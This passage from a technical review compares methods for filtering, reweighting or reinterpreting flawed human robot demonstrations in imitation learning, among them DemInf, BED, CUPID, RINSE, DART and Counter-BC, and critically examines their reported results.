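| Filtered by gripper timing | 0.804 | 13.3% | 16.6 |
| Filtered by isolation forest | 0.440 | 3.3% | 0.0 |

Gripper timing was the best detector but produced one of the worst policies. Bedi found that it kept many damaged demonstrations in which the gripper opened relatively late. Removing the earliest releases may also have made the error more consistent, since the remaining releases happened closer together.

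The good results are harder to explain. The filters kept 60 demonstrations, but only 16 clean ones were available, so even a perfect score would have kept 44 damaged ones and reduced their share only from 80% to 73%. Such a small change seems unlikely to normally raise success from 3% to 90%. One possible explanation is that the policy's predicted gripper command was near the boundary between open and closed, so a small change in the data determined whether the robot dropped the bowl almost every time or almost never. This would also explain why results varied so much between seeds. The filters might have ranked in a different order if they had kept 16 demonstrations instead of 60.

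Three of the scores (nearest neighbors, trajectory alignment and the isolation forest) also used a reference set of clean demonstrations, which is rarely available in practice. Anyone who has a verified clean set could train on it instead, which worked better than any filter here.

Bedi also found that episode length could make detection look far better than it was. Successful recordings ended after about 325 steps, while damaged ones ran to the limit of 500. The isolation forest had an AUROC of 1.000 on the full recordings, but only 0.440 after Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps. The same problem could affect tests on human demonstrations when recording stops automatically at success, because the length of the file then indicates the outcome.

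### Large variance and artificial errors

The same design gave very different results on other tasks. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) used three LIBERO tasks and five seeds, again with early release in 80% of the demonstrations. Without filtering, average success on the three tasks was 10.7%, 64.0% and 13.3%, although the text describes all three as single-digit. On the second task, the standard deviation was 38 points. One filter on that task produced success rates of 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% across the five seeds, averaging 58%, which is lower than without a filter.

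That study tested scoring each phase of a task separately, with a different score for each, but this never gave the best result. Bedi attributes this to dilution, because early release affects only the lifting phase and averaging over four phases gives the useful signal a quarter of the weight. The explanation is plausible, but the results swing so much that five seeds are too few to rank the filters reliably. The other two studies, with three seeds, provide even weaker evidence.

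Results also depend on how researchers imitate human error. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines slow drift with short bursts that represent quick corrections, at two strengths. *Diffusion Stabilizer Policy for Automated Surgical Robot Manipulations* (2025) adds several types of random error to simulated surgery, and programs whole failed movements by giving the robot extra waypoints. Two of the random errors are partly systematic, although the paper calls them noise, because their averages are not zero. One has an average of 0.05, and the other follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.2. Each applies half the time, so they shift the recorded actions by an average of 0.025 and 0.1, respectively.

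People's errors are less uniform than any of these. The beginners in the ice-cream study, for example, made many of their corrections near the jar and the cup. Bedi's policies were also small networks that predict a single action. Generative policies may react differently, perhaps gaining more from varied data and losing more when filtering reduces that variety.

### Disturbing the robot instead of the recording

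In all of these tests, the damaged recordings contain actions that an agent should not copy. Disturbing the robot during a demonstration can instead help training if the demonstrator corrects the error. Suppose an operator is moving an arm straight ahead and a disturbance pushes it a centimeter to the left. The operator steers right, so the recording includes an example of how to recover from being too far left. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such examples.

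The difference is which action the dataset stores. If the demonstrator commands a and the robot carries out a + ε, where ε is the disturbance, the dataset should pair the observation with a. Storing a + ε would teach the policy to reproduce the disturbance.

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* compared the two in a simulation where a point has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The demonstrator was a program. In one version, random noise disturbed the point's movement but the recorded actions were correct. In the other, the noise was in the demonstrator's actions, so the recordings contained it. The researchers matched the noise levels so that both versions covered an equally wide range of situations. These are success rates averaged over four noise levels, with little disturbance during testing:

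| Number of demonstrations | Disturbed movement, correct actions | Noisy actions | Noisy actions and disturbed movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.4% | 85.8% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 97.8% |

Noisy actions did less harm when there were more demonstrations, as expected if random errors average out. Disturbing the movement as well removed nearly all the harm, even with ten demonstrations. In the harder task of placing a square nut on a peg, 50 demonstrations with disturbed movement gave 70.0% success, compared with 57.7% for a matching level of action noise. But doubling the disturbance reduced success to 30.0%, probably because it spread the demonstrations too thinly.

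*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* found the same contrast in a simulated running robot. Storing the intended actions improved the policy, while storing the noisy ones was, in the paper's word, "catastrophic". The paper also recommends keeping some undisturbed demonstrations. Disturbances push the robot off its normal path, so a policy trained only on disturbed demonstrations may not learn that path accurately. With an equal mix, the paper proves a bound of the form

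error of the policy's trajectory ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × error on the training distribution

where T is the length of the task and σ the size of the disturbance. Within the limits of the proof, a larger disturbance gives a better guarantee, because it shows the policy how to recover from larger errors. *Support2Sim* (2026) uses a similar mix, disturbing the arm in every second demonstration and storing the clean action.

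### Disturbances that human operators have to correct

Programs always know the right correction, but people might not keep up. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, introduced the method and tested it with human operators. They wanted the disturbances to resemble the errors that the trained policy would make. Their procedure is to collect a few demonstrations, train a first policy and measure how its actions differ from the demonstrator's:

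Σ = average of (a_policy − a_demonstrator)(a_policy − a_demonstrator)ᵀ

This matrix records how large the errors are in each direction and which errors tend to occur together. If the policy errs mostly sideways, the disturbances in the next demonstrations will also be mostly sideways. The researchers can scale up the disturbances, since a policy acting alone is likely to make larger errors than it makes on the demonstrator's path.

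Four people with experience in robotics taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each recorded 10 undisturbed demonstrations and then 30 more under each of three conditions. Policies succeeded in 49% of attempts when the 30 extra demonstrations were undisturbed, 79% when they had disturbances at three times the estimated variance, and 72% at six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger disturbances may have been too much for the operators, but with four people the difference between 79% and 72% is too small to show this.

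Disturbing the demonstrator also lowers the robot's performance during training less than DAgger does, because DAgger lets a partly trained policy take control. In a simulated humanoid, the disturbances reduced the demonstrator's reward by 5%, while the policies DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the demonstrator.

It is less clear whether the disturbances need to match the policy's errors. In Laskey and colleagues' simulations, equally strong noise in every direction worked poorly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* later reported that such noise worked reliably and that DART's noise was sometimes too aggressive. The two papers used different noise strengths, which may explain why their results differ.

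In *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared random and learned disturbances on a physical robot. Three operators performed tasks that required precision. Random disturbances moved the arm by up to 1.5 or 3 millimeters along each axis, depending on the task. The learned disturbances came from a second policy that adjusted the operator's commands and was trained during collection to help complete the task. At first its adjustments were nearly random and often unhelpful. As it improved, its remaining errors were meant to resemble those of a policy trained on the same data. Each disturbance lasted half a second because operators in early experiments struggled to react to faster changes.

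| Task | Undisturbed | Random disturbance | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cable through a narrow port | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balance two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Remove a keycap from a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

These success rates are for behavior cloning and are averaged over five or nine separate rounds of data collection. Random disturbance had little clear benefit, since even the 11-point gain on the cable task is about the size of its standard error. A second training method, which also estimates the value of each action, gained 21 points from random disturbance on the cable task but lost 14 on the keycap task.

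Li and colleagues also looked at when operators made corrections while balancing the cubes. With random disturbance, many corrections came after the robot had released the cubes and was moving away, so these taught it little. With learned disturbance, most came while the robot was placing the cubes, which is when nearly all failures occur. However, learned disturbance eventually raised the operators' success rate too, so part of its advantage may come from better demonstrations rather than from more useful corrections.

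Disturbances can also change the scene or the instruction instead of the controls. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), a second person moves the object before the robot can grasp it or changes the instruction partway through, and the operator has to adapt. The recording has to include the new instruction from the moment it changes, or it will contain an intent mismatch. A comparable method for computer use would open an unexpected dialog box during a recording so that the demonstrator shows how to close it and resume the task.

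## Trials of filtering on real human demonstrations

With real recordings, researchers have no list of errors like Bedi's, so they mainly judge a filter by the success rate of a policy trained on the demonstrations it keeps. Comparing that policy with one trained on all the data shows whether filtering helped, while a comparison with one trained on a random subset of the same size shows whether the filter's ranking is better than chance. A filter can beat random selection and still not improve on the full dataset, because removing demonstrations leaves the policy with less to learn from.

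### Scores based on consistency

One approach is to keep demonstrations whose actions are easy to predict from the situation. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced a filter of this kind called DemInf. It uses the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of all the actions in the dataset, and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the situation is known. Suppose two screens appear equally often, and the correct button is the left one on the first screen and the right one on the second. If people never make a mistake, H(A) is 1 bit and H(A | S) is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If they press the wrong button 10% of the time on each screen, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. The H(A) term prevents a trivial solution in which everyone presses the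 left button on both screens. Their actions would be perfectly predictable, but H(A) would be 0, and so would the mutual information.

Robot data has too many dimensions for this kind of counting. DemInf first trains two neural networks, which compress each state and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. For every state-action pair, it then finds the distance to the k-th most similar pair, using the larger of the distance in state and the distance in action. Finally, it counts how many other states (n_s) and how many other actions (n_a) lie within that distance. Leaving out constants, the pair's score is

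−ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. If an operator does something unusual in a common situation, the nearest similar pair is far away, and many states with different actions lie within that distance. With n_a at 4, an increase in n_s from 4 to 40 lowers the score from −3.0 to −5.2.

A demonstration's score is the average of its steps' scores. Hejna and colleagues advise against removing individual low-scoring steps, because some essential moments are hard to predict. For example, even skilled operators vary in exactly when they close the gripper.

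The trials of DemInf used two kinds of robot data. The first, RoboCrowd, contains demonstrations by members of the public, who used a two-armed robot to pick candy out of bins. The two candy tasks had 40 demonstrations each, about half of them from experts. The other data came from two tasks on a Franka robot arm, with 60 and 80 demonstrations. Operators deliberately performed half of these demonstrations badly by dropping objects, taking long routes or moving jerkily.

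On all four tasks, the half of the demonstrations with the best DemInf scores produced a better policy than a random half, and on three tasks it also beat the full dataset. On the fourth, putting a pen in a cup, all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than the 30 with the best scores, even though half of the 60 were deliberately bad. Hejna and colleagues think the policy needed more examples to learn to interpret the images in this harder task. Each policy made only 10 or 15 attempts, so small differences could be due to chance.

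The deliberate errors were also easy to detect. Another filter, which estimates progress toward the goal, did well on the Franka tasks too, probably because the bad demonstrations were much longer. A long pause can wrongly raise a demonstration's DemInf score, because a robot that stands still is very predictable. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses and failed demonstrations before applying DemInf.

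Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, studied errors that beginners make naturally. Their Layman V1.0 dataset contains 1,200 demonstrations of three simulated and two real tasks. Fifteen people with no experience of robotics took part, controlling the robot by tilting a phone. Some struggled but eventually completed the task, while others failed. The researchers replaced 20% of a set of expert demonstrations with one kind or the other and trained a policy with memory on each mixture. They then applied their filter, BED (Behavior Cloning for Error Detection), to the mixture with failures:

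| Task | Experts only | 20% clumsy but successful | 20% failed | 20% failed, after BED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube (simulated) | 99% | 73% | 71% | 90% |
| Move a can (simulated) | 69% | 60% | 59% | 67% |
| Place a square nut (simulated) | 57% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Close a drawer (real) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Put a spoon in a cup (real) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

Clumsy successes did about as much harm as failures, so removing only the failures from a beginner's recordings may not be enough. This seems to conflict with robomimic, where adding the least skilled operators' demonstrations helped a policy with memory. But in the Layman study, beginners' demonstrations replaced expert ones instead of adding to them, and the beginners may have been less skilled than robomimic's operators.

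BED gives each demonstration a weight w between 0 and 1 and trains a policy at the same time. In simplified form, it minimizes

Σ w_i e_i + k (m n − Σ w_i)²

Here e_i is the policy's average squared error on demonstration i, n is the number of demonstrations, m is the share assumed to be correct, and k sets how strictly the weights must match that share. The loss is lowest when the high weights go to demonstrations that a single policy can fit simultaneously. The full version of the loss also penalizes paths that differ from the weighted average path. BED then rounds the weights to 0 or 1 and discards the demonstrations with weight 0.

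With m set to 0.8, BED missed 15 of the 104 failed demonstrations by lay users. It missed 27 of 104 when the errors were deliberate, as when an expert picked up an object efficiently and then threw it away. Sojib and Begum attribute this to the skilled movements that these recordings share with correct demonstrations.

The correct demonstrations for each task came from experts, so the filter mainly had to separate an expert's recordings from those of beginners. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) later acknowledged in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* that a dataset made entirely by beginners may have no consistent majority. The trial also did not compare the filtered data with a random subset. But random removal would have left about 20% of the data wrong, so it is unlikely to explain an increase from 0% to 100%.

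### Tracing test results back to demonstrations

Demonstrations can be consistent and still teach a strategy that fails. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore start from the trained policy's own attempts at the task. They estimate how its expected return, J, would change if a single demonstration ξ counted slightly more in training. The return of an attempt is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The estimate is

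influence(ξ) = −∇J(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇ℓ(ξ) is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstration. It points in the direction that makes the policy fit this demonstration worse, and the minus sign reverses it.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises when the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives small shifts in directions that the other demonstrations constrain tightly and larger shifts elsewhere.
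- ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. Its product with the parameter shift is the estimated change in return.

A positive result means the demonstration helps. Reversing the sign and dividing by the number of demonstrations gives the estimated effect of removing the demonstration.

The difficulty is ∇J, since nobody has a formula for how a robot's success depends on its parameters. Agia and colleagues use a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

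∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ ∇ log π_θ(a′ | s′)]

The sum covers every step of an attempt τ, and R(τ) is that attempt's return. Averaging over real attempts gives an estimate. A demonstration's influence rises if training on it makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, and falls if it makes the actions in failed attempts more likely.

Ranking demonstrations by influence requires test runs, and Agia and colleagues used 100 per task in simulation and 25 on real robots. In simulation, the ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simpler tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder task with two arms. Calculating the influences takes about as much computing as training the policy. The formula is also less exact in practice, because the method approximates the Hessian and, for the generative policies in the trial, replaces the probability of an action with a related quantity.

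One of the robot trials shows that a filter can help even when no demonstrator made a mistake. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book was alone and vertically if another book lay on top. Of the 120 demonstrations, 60 showed a single book against a white background, 20 a stacked book against white and 40 a stacked book against a dark background. Three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. The trained policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if the books were stacked, which made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. Removing the half of the demonstrations with the lowest influence raised this to 84%, mainly by rebalancing the data.

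Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the test runs with a small validation set of demonstrations known to be good. Their score for a training step is

score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

where the maximum covers all steps (s′, a′) in the validation set. g is the gradient of the log-probability that the policy assigns to an action, scaled to a length of 1. The product is close to 1 if learning from the training step would also make the validation step's action more likely. Unlike CUPID, this score leaves out the Hessian to save computing.

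Earlier influence methods average over the validation set. Lee and colleagues take the maximum because different parts of a task have little in common. Suppose the validation set has 100 steps. A training step that shows a good grasp has a product of 0.9 with the one validation step that shows the same grasp and 0 with the rest, so it averages 0.009. A less specific training step with a product of 0.05 with every validation step averages 0.05 and would rank higher. With the maximum, the good grasp scores 0.9 and the less specific step scores 0.05. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on a banana-grasping task, the maximum detected failures better and led to a higher success rate. A wrong action could still match one of many validation steps by chance, but the filter averages the scores over each demonstration, which should reduce the effect of such matches.

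The paper's summary gives gains of up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots. These are percentage points, measured against the best competing filter:

| Trial | Training data | Quality over Quantity | Best competing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can (simulated) | 100 successes, 100 failures | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Grasp a banana (real) | 60 successes, 40 failures | 86.7% | 56.7% |

The relative gains are 31% and 53%. The competing filters choose training steps that resemble the validation demonstrations in appearance or motion. The robot results come from three runs and vary by about 9 points for the new method and 18 for its competitor.

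The setup of these two trials also favored filtering. The filter kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successes, a number that people may not know in practice. It had to separate successes from failures, which an operator could do by pressing a button after each attempt. The paper does not compare the filtered demonstrations with a random subset.

In another trial, closer to CUPID, Lee and colleagues trained a policy to open a cabinet and used 20 of its own attempts as the validation set. Five attempts succeeded and 15 failed, so the researchers subtracted each demonstration's score on the failures from its score on the successes. Training on the 100 highest-scoring of the 150 demonstrations gave a higher success rate than training on all of them.

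### Scores based on movement

Jittery motion is easier to measure than influence. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, rank demonstrations by smoothness alone, using two scores under the name RINSE. The first, spectral arc length (SAL), comes from rehabilitation medicine. It breaks the speed of the robot's hand down into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve:

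SAL = −Σ √((f_k − f_(k−1))² + (L_k − L_(k−1))²)

Here f_k is a frequency and L_k is the logarithm of the signal's strength at that frequency. Jitter makes the curve longer and the score more negative. The other score, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), measures how far the robot's recorded path departs from a simple smooth curve fitted to it. It treats the periods before and after each change in gripper contact separately, so it is less likely to penalize the abrupt change when the robot touches an object.

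The trials on a real robot included random subsets, averaged over three draws:

| Task | Demonstrations kept | Random | TED | SAL | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 150 of 200 | 64% | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| Push a block | 100 of 200 | 59% | 88% | 84% | 68% |
| Push a block | 50 of 200 | 52% | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| Pick and place | 40 of 80 | 55% | 76% | 68% | 76% |

With 100 demonstrations, TED led to 22 successes in 25 attempts, compared with 17 for the full dataset, a difference that could be due to chance. The random subsets led to 44 successes in 75 attempts, and chance is a much less likely explanation for TED's lead over them. The evidence that smoothness is a useful way to rank these demonstrations is therefore stronger than the evidence that filtering them works better than using them all. In pick and place, TED only equaled the full dataset.

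In simulation, Kulkarni and colleagues compared training on filtered and unfiltered data for five sets of robomimic demonstrations. SAL improved the success rate on four and TED on two. The largest gain was on a task where two arms transport an object. Training on the 50 demonstrations with the best SAL scores gave a 55% success rate, compared with 39% for all 300. On a tool-hanging task, TED lowered the success rate from 63% to 58%, while SAL raised it to 71%. TED did better than SAL on the real robot, so it is hard to know in advance which to use.

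These simulated trials had no random subsets, but one compared two halves of a dataset. Among 100 demonstrations of the nut task by skilled operators, the smoothest half by TED gave 82% and the least smooth half 47%. So smoothness can distinguish between demonstrations even when all the operators are good. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failures. Without that step, smoothness can mislead, as it did in Bedi's test with dropped objects.

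The power-spectrum metric of Sojib and colleagues is simpler still. It applies a Fourier transform to the position of the robot's hand along each of three axes and adds up the power at all frequencies:

W = Σ |X(Ω)|²

X(Ω) is the strength of the signal at frequency Ω. The filter discards the demonstrations with the highest W because jerky motion adds power at high frequencies.

This reasoning has a problem if the sum includes every frequency. By Parseval's theorem, W then equals the number of samples times the sum of the squared positions, regardless of their order. A hand that moves once, through positions 0, 0, 1, 1, and a hand that jitters through 0, 1, 0, 1 both have a W of 8. Making the single movement at half speed (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) raises W to 32. As printed, the formula therefore mainly favors short recordings over long ones. It could still be a useful filter, because beginners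 take longer, but the researchers compared it only with path length and jerk, not with duration.

Their trial is nonetheless valuable because it tests several filters on the same data. One dataset was robomimic, and the other was Layman2, with 300 demonstrations per task from 15 non-experts. Each filter removed half the demonstrations. These are success rates averaged over two tasks and two types of input, images and exact object positions:

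| Training data | Robomimic | Layman2 |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 91% | 25% |
| Best half according to human quality labels | 93% | 50% |
| Best half according to DemInf | 94% | 48% |
| Best half according to CUPID | 88% | 19% |
| Best half according to the power spectrum | 94% | 55% |

There was little room for improvement on Robomimic, but two of the filters roughly doubled the success rate on the beginners' data. The researchers compared the filters with random removal only by the average quality label of the remaining demonstrations, and did not train policies on data with demonstrations removed at random. Random removal seems unlikely to double a success rate, but without that control it is unclear how much of the gain came from each filter's ranking.

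On both datasets, CUPID did worse than no filtering. This conflicts with Agia and colleagues' results, in which CUPID matched or outperformed DemInf on robomimic tasks. The fixed rule of removing half the data may partly explain the conflict, since Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration of the nut task lowered success, whereas about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube. Differences in implementation may also matter, since each team ran the other methods as baselines for its own.

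Sojib and colleagues also recruited five older adults at a retirement facility, four of whom gave ages between 79 and 86. After half an hour of practice, each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, separately on each person's demonstrations and tested each resulting policy 20 times. Policies trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 15% of attempts on average. When 40% of the demonstrations were removed before training, the average rose to 27% with DemInf and 38% with the power-spectrum metric. The power-spectrum filter improved the result for all five people, but DemInf did better for one of them (35% compared with 15%). The trial did not include policies trained on random subsets of the demonstrations.

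### When two filters disagree

Suppose a robot has to tuck a bin under a shelf. In three of five demonstrations the operator slides the bin, and in the other two lifts it into a better position first. Lifting is less smooth because it involves more starts and stops. After the recordings, someone puts a weight in the bin, and sliding now works 20% of the time and lifting 80%. If the policy chooses each strategy as often as it appears in the data, its success rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%.

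| Demonstration | Strategy | Roughness | Influence on success rate | Smoothness filter | Influence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slide | 1.0 | −0.24 | Keep | Keep |
| B | Slide | 1.1 | −0.24 | Keep | Remove |
| C | Slide | 1.3 | −0.24 | Keep | Remove |
| D | Lift | 2.4 | +0.36 | Remove | Keep |
| E | Lift | 2.6 | +0.36 | Remove | Keep |

Each demonstration's influence can be calculated from the shares. Giving demonstration D a small extra weight ε lowers the share of sliding by about 0.6ε. Since lifting succeeds 60 percentage points more often, the success rate rises by 0.6 × 0.6ε = 0.36ε. By this formula, removing D would lower the success rate by 0.36 / 5, or 7.2 points. It actually falls by 9 points, because the formula is only a linear approximation.

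If each filter keeps three demonstrations, the smoothness filter leaves a policy that always slides and succeeds 20% of the time. The influence filter keeps D, E and one of the three tied demonstrations, and the resulting policy succeeds 60% of the time. Random subsets of three would average 44%, so the smoothness filter does worse than random selection here. If sliding had remained the more reliable strategy, both filters would have kept A, B and C.

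Agia and colleagues ran a similar trial on a real robot, with 80 demonstrations of sliding a bin and 40 of lifting it. After they changed how the bin's weight was distributed, a policy trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin and failed in every attempt. CUPID still worked without any successful runs to learn from, because the sliding demonstrations had made the failed actions more likely. Policies trained on the data it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. DemInf rated the more varied lifting demonstrations as lower in quality, and the policy trained on its selection continued to slide the bin. However, the comparison favored CUPID because its test runs used the altered bin, while DemInf had only the original recordings.

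### Rare but useful behavior

This trial supports a common objection to filtering, that unusual demonstrations may be the only ones that show how to handle a difficult situation. The objection applies most to filters that favor consistency. BED, for example, assumes that correct demonstrations resemble each other, so a better method used by only one demonstrator looks like a mistake.

Influence methods can identify a rare behavior as useful only if the situation that requires it arises during testing. If a drawer jams in 5% of attempts, there is a 28% chance that it never jams in 25 test runs, and a 60% chance that a validation set of ten demonstrations contains no jammed drawer. In either case, recordings of how to free the drawer may appear useless.

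Discarding parts of demonstrations instead of whole ones might preserve more useful data. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025), in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, point out that a failed demonstration can contain good segments, and propose a second stage after BED that divides recordings into subtasks and removes those that differ most from the typical version. This would save a good grasp from a recording in which the robot later dropped the object, but it would still remove segments for being unusual. When Lee and colleagues selected individual steps, they got many near-identical grasping moments and lost much of the reaching motion and some alternative strategies, and the success rate was lower than when they selected whole demonstrations.

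### What the filters require

| Filter | What people must supply | Robot test runs | Trained policy | Compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemInf | Successful demonstrations | None | Not needed | Yes |
| BED | Estimated share of correct demonstrations (not always necessary) | None | Trained during filtering | No |
| CUPID | Success or failure of each test run | 25 to 100 | Needed | Yes |
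| Quality over Quantity | About ten good demonstrations | None, though they can replace the good demonstrations | Needed | No |
| RINSE | Successful demonstrations | None | Not needed | On the real robot only |
| Power spectrum | Nothing | None | Not needed | By quality labels only |

The computing time differs even more. In Sojib and colleagues' comparison, ranking the demonstrations of one task took about 10 seconds with the power spectrum, five hours with DemInf and six hours with CUPID. CUPID's test runs may add little work, because most teams test their policies anyway. The demonstrations it selects can also be used to train other models. Agia and colleagues selected demonstrations using small policies, then fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained policy, on that selection. π0 did better than when they fine-tuned it on all the data.

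BED can sometimes determine how many demonstrations to remove. Sojib and Begum tested it on the can task without giving it an assumed share of correct demonstrations, using sets of 150 in which 10% to 40% were failures. It missed at most five failures per set and wrongly discarded two or three correct demonstrations. The other filters rank the demonstrations, and in these trials the researchers chose how many to keep. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several cutoffs, which means training and testing a policy for each. Choosing a cutoff may therefore take a lot of robot time, even when the ranking itself takes none.

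All of these trials involved robots. Smoothness has no obvious equivalent for computer use, since a steady mouse movement can end on the wrong button. CUPID's approach seems easier to transfer, because benchmarks such as OSWorld already have scripts that check whether each attempt succeeded.

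## Trials of learning from imperfect demonstrations without discarding them

Some methods keep flawed demonstrations and try to infer what the person meant to do. Nobody can observe intent directly, so each method relies on an assumption about how mistakes differ from intended behavior.

### Nearby actions as possible intentions

An air hockey player who hits the puck slightly off-center probably meant to hit it in the middle. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, turn this idea into a training method called Counter-BC. They assume that all the demonstrators are trying to teach the same policy, and that each recorded action is the intended one plus an error. Every action within a chosen radius Δ of the recorded one is a candidate for what the person intended. Training minimizes

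L(θ) = −Σ Σ w(a′) log π_θ(a′ | s)

where the first sum covers all recorded observation-action pairs and the second covers the candidates a′ for each pair. The weight w(a′) is the policy's own probability for that candidate, divided by the total for all the pair's candidates. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw candidate actions around each recorded action.
2. Calculate the policy's probability for each candidate and convert these probabilities into weights that add up to 1.
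3. Adjust the policy to make the heavily weighted candidates more likely, then return to step 2.

Counter-BC's weights reinforce the actions the policy already makes most likely, so the policy settles on one action near the recorded one. Suppose three operators in almost the same position steer by 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and the radius is 0.4. Any value from 0.1 to 0.4 is within the radius of all three actions, so a policy that puts most of its probability on one of these values has a very low loss. Plain behavior cloning would train the policy toward the mean, about 0.27, which is also in this range. The two methods differ more when data is scarce, because plain behavior cloning then tends to pull the policy toward each noisy example, while Counter-BC allows a smoother policy that passes near the examples.

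For the main trial, 20 students practiced for a few minutes, then each used a joystick to play air hockey with a robot arm for two minutes. The researchers trained policies on 200 to 3,200 observation-action pairs from the pooled recordings, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. Counter-BC averaged more hits than plain behavior cloning and two variants that favor consistent behavior. But the largest training set covered only 160 seconds of the roughly 40 minutes recorded. Random errors average out as data increases, so plain behavior cloning might have caught up if trained on all the recordings.

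Sagheb and Losey also report relative improvements on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Improvement over plain behavior cloning | Improvement over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Driving across an intersection | 10% | 8% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 39% | 38% |
| Car racing | 2,370% | 276% |
| Moving a can (robomimic) | 21% | 11% |

In the racing task, the car drove about 25 times as far as it did with plain behavior cloning, which mainly shows how little plain cloning achieved there.

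Users have to choose the radius by hand. The researchers recommend 0.2 to 0.5 after scaling the actions to a standard size, with larger values for less skilled demonstrators. If the radius is much larger than the actual errors, Counter-BC can do worse than plain behavior cloning because it smooths away necessary details. It also can't correct an error that every demonstrator makes, since the simplest policy near all the recordings will contain that error. Beginners' detours and pauses pose a similar problem, because they last many steps and the intended action may lie well outside the radius.

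If people pass an obstacle on both sides, Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to settle on one side, but their formula suggests that this depends on the radius. If half the operators steer 0.3 to the left and half steer 0.3 to the right, steering straight ahead is within a radius of 0.4 of both groups' actions. A policy that confidently drives into the obstacle would then have a very low loss.

Counter-BC does not fix intent mismatch either. If demonstrators pursue different goals, the researchers expect the policy to learn only one of them, and they suggest sorting the recordings by goal first. The method suits robot movements better than clicks, because a click 30 pixels from the intended button may delete a file instead of saving it.

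### Scores for individual steps

Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, make the stronger assumption that people moving a robot toward an object intend to go in a straight line, so any other movement is an error. Their method, CIQL, measures the angle between each movement and the direct line to the target. It gives the movement a confidence score, which is close to 1 for a straight movement, 0.5 at half of a chosen "noise angle", and close to 0 beyond the full noise angle.

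The robot also has to practice the task. From the demonstrations and its own attempts, the algorithm learns a function that estimates the long-term value of each action, and then adjusts the policy to choose actions with high values. One version of CIQL gives low-confidence steps little or no weight, which amounts to removing the worst of them. The other penalizes them. In the penalizing version, the reward for an action is

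r = 2(w ρ_demonstrator − α ρ_policy) / ρ_demonstrator

Here w is the confidence score, α is the average score in the dataset, and ρ is how often the demonstrator or the policy takes that action in that situation. If w is 0, the reward is negative, and it falls further as the robot repeats the error more often.

In the trial, people used a handheld device to steer a simulated arm toward an object and grasp it. The researchers sorted the demonstrations into quick successes, slow successes and failures to finish within 25 seconds. These are the success rates for training sets of 30 demonstrations:

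| Demonstrations | No scores | Noisy steps removed, no scores for the rest | Noisy steps penalized, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 66.9% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Slow | 38.1% | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Quick and slow | 27.7% | 51.4% | 91.9% |
| Quick and failed | 57.0% | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| Slow and failed | 32.4% | 62.5% | 65.9% |

The last two columns compare removing noisy steps with penalizing them, but the penalizing version also scores the remaining steps. When both versions used scores, penalizing gave an average success rate 10.2 percentage points higher than removing.

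Bu and colleagues also conclude that penalizing noise matches human intent better. Their main evidence is that the reward function learned with penalties gave lower totals to longer demonstrations (a correlation of −0.92), while the one learned without penalties did not (0.46). This is weak evidence about intent, because longer demonstrations usually contain more crooked movements, and a method that penalizes crooked movements will tend to give those demonstrations lower totals whatever the person wanted.

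In a better test, the demonstrators were told not to touch the table, so their intention was clear. In 100 attempts, the robot touched it 17 times when trained with noisy steps removed and 8 times when trained with penalties. Penalties helped, but neither version fully learned to avoid the table.

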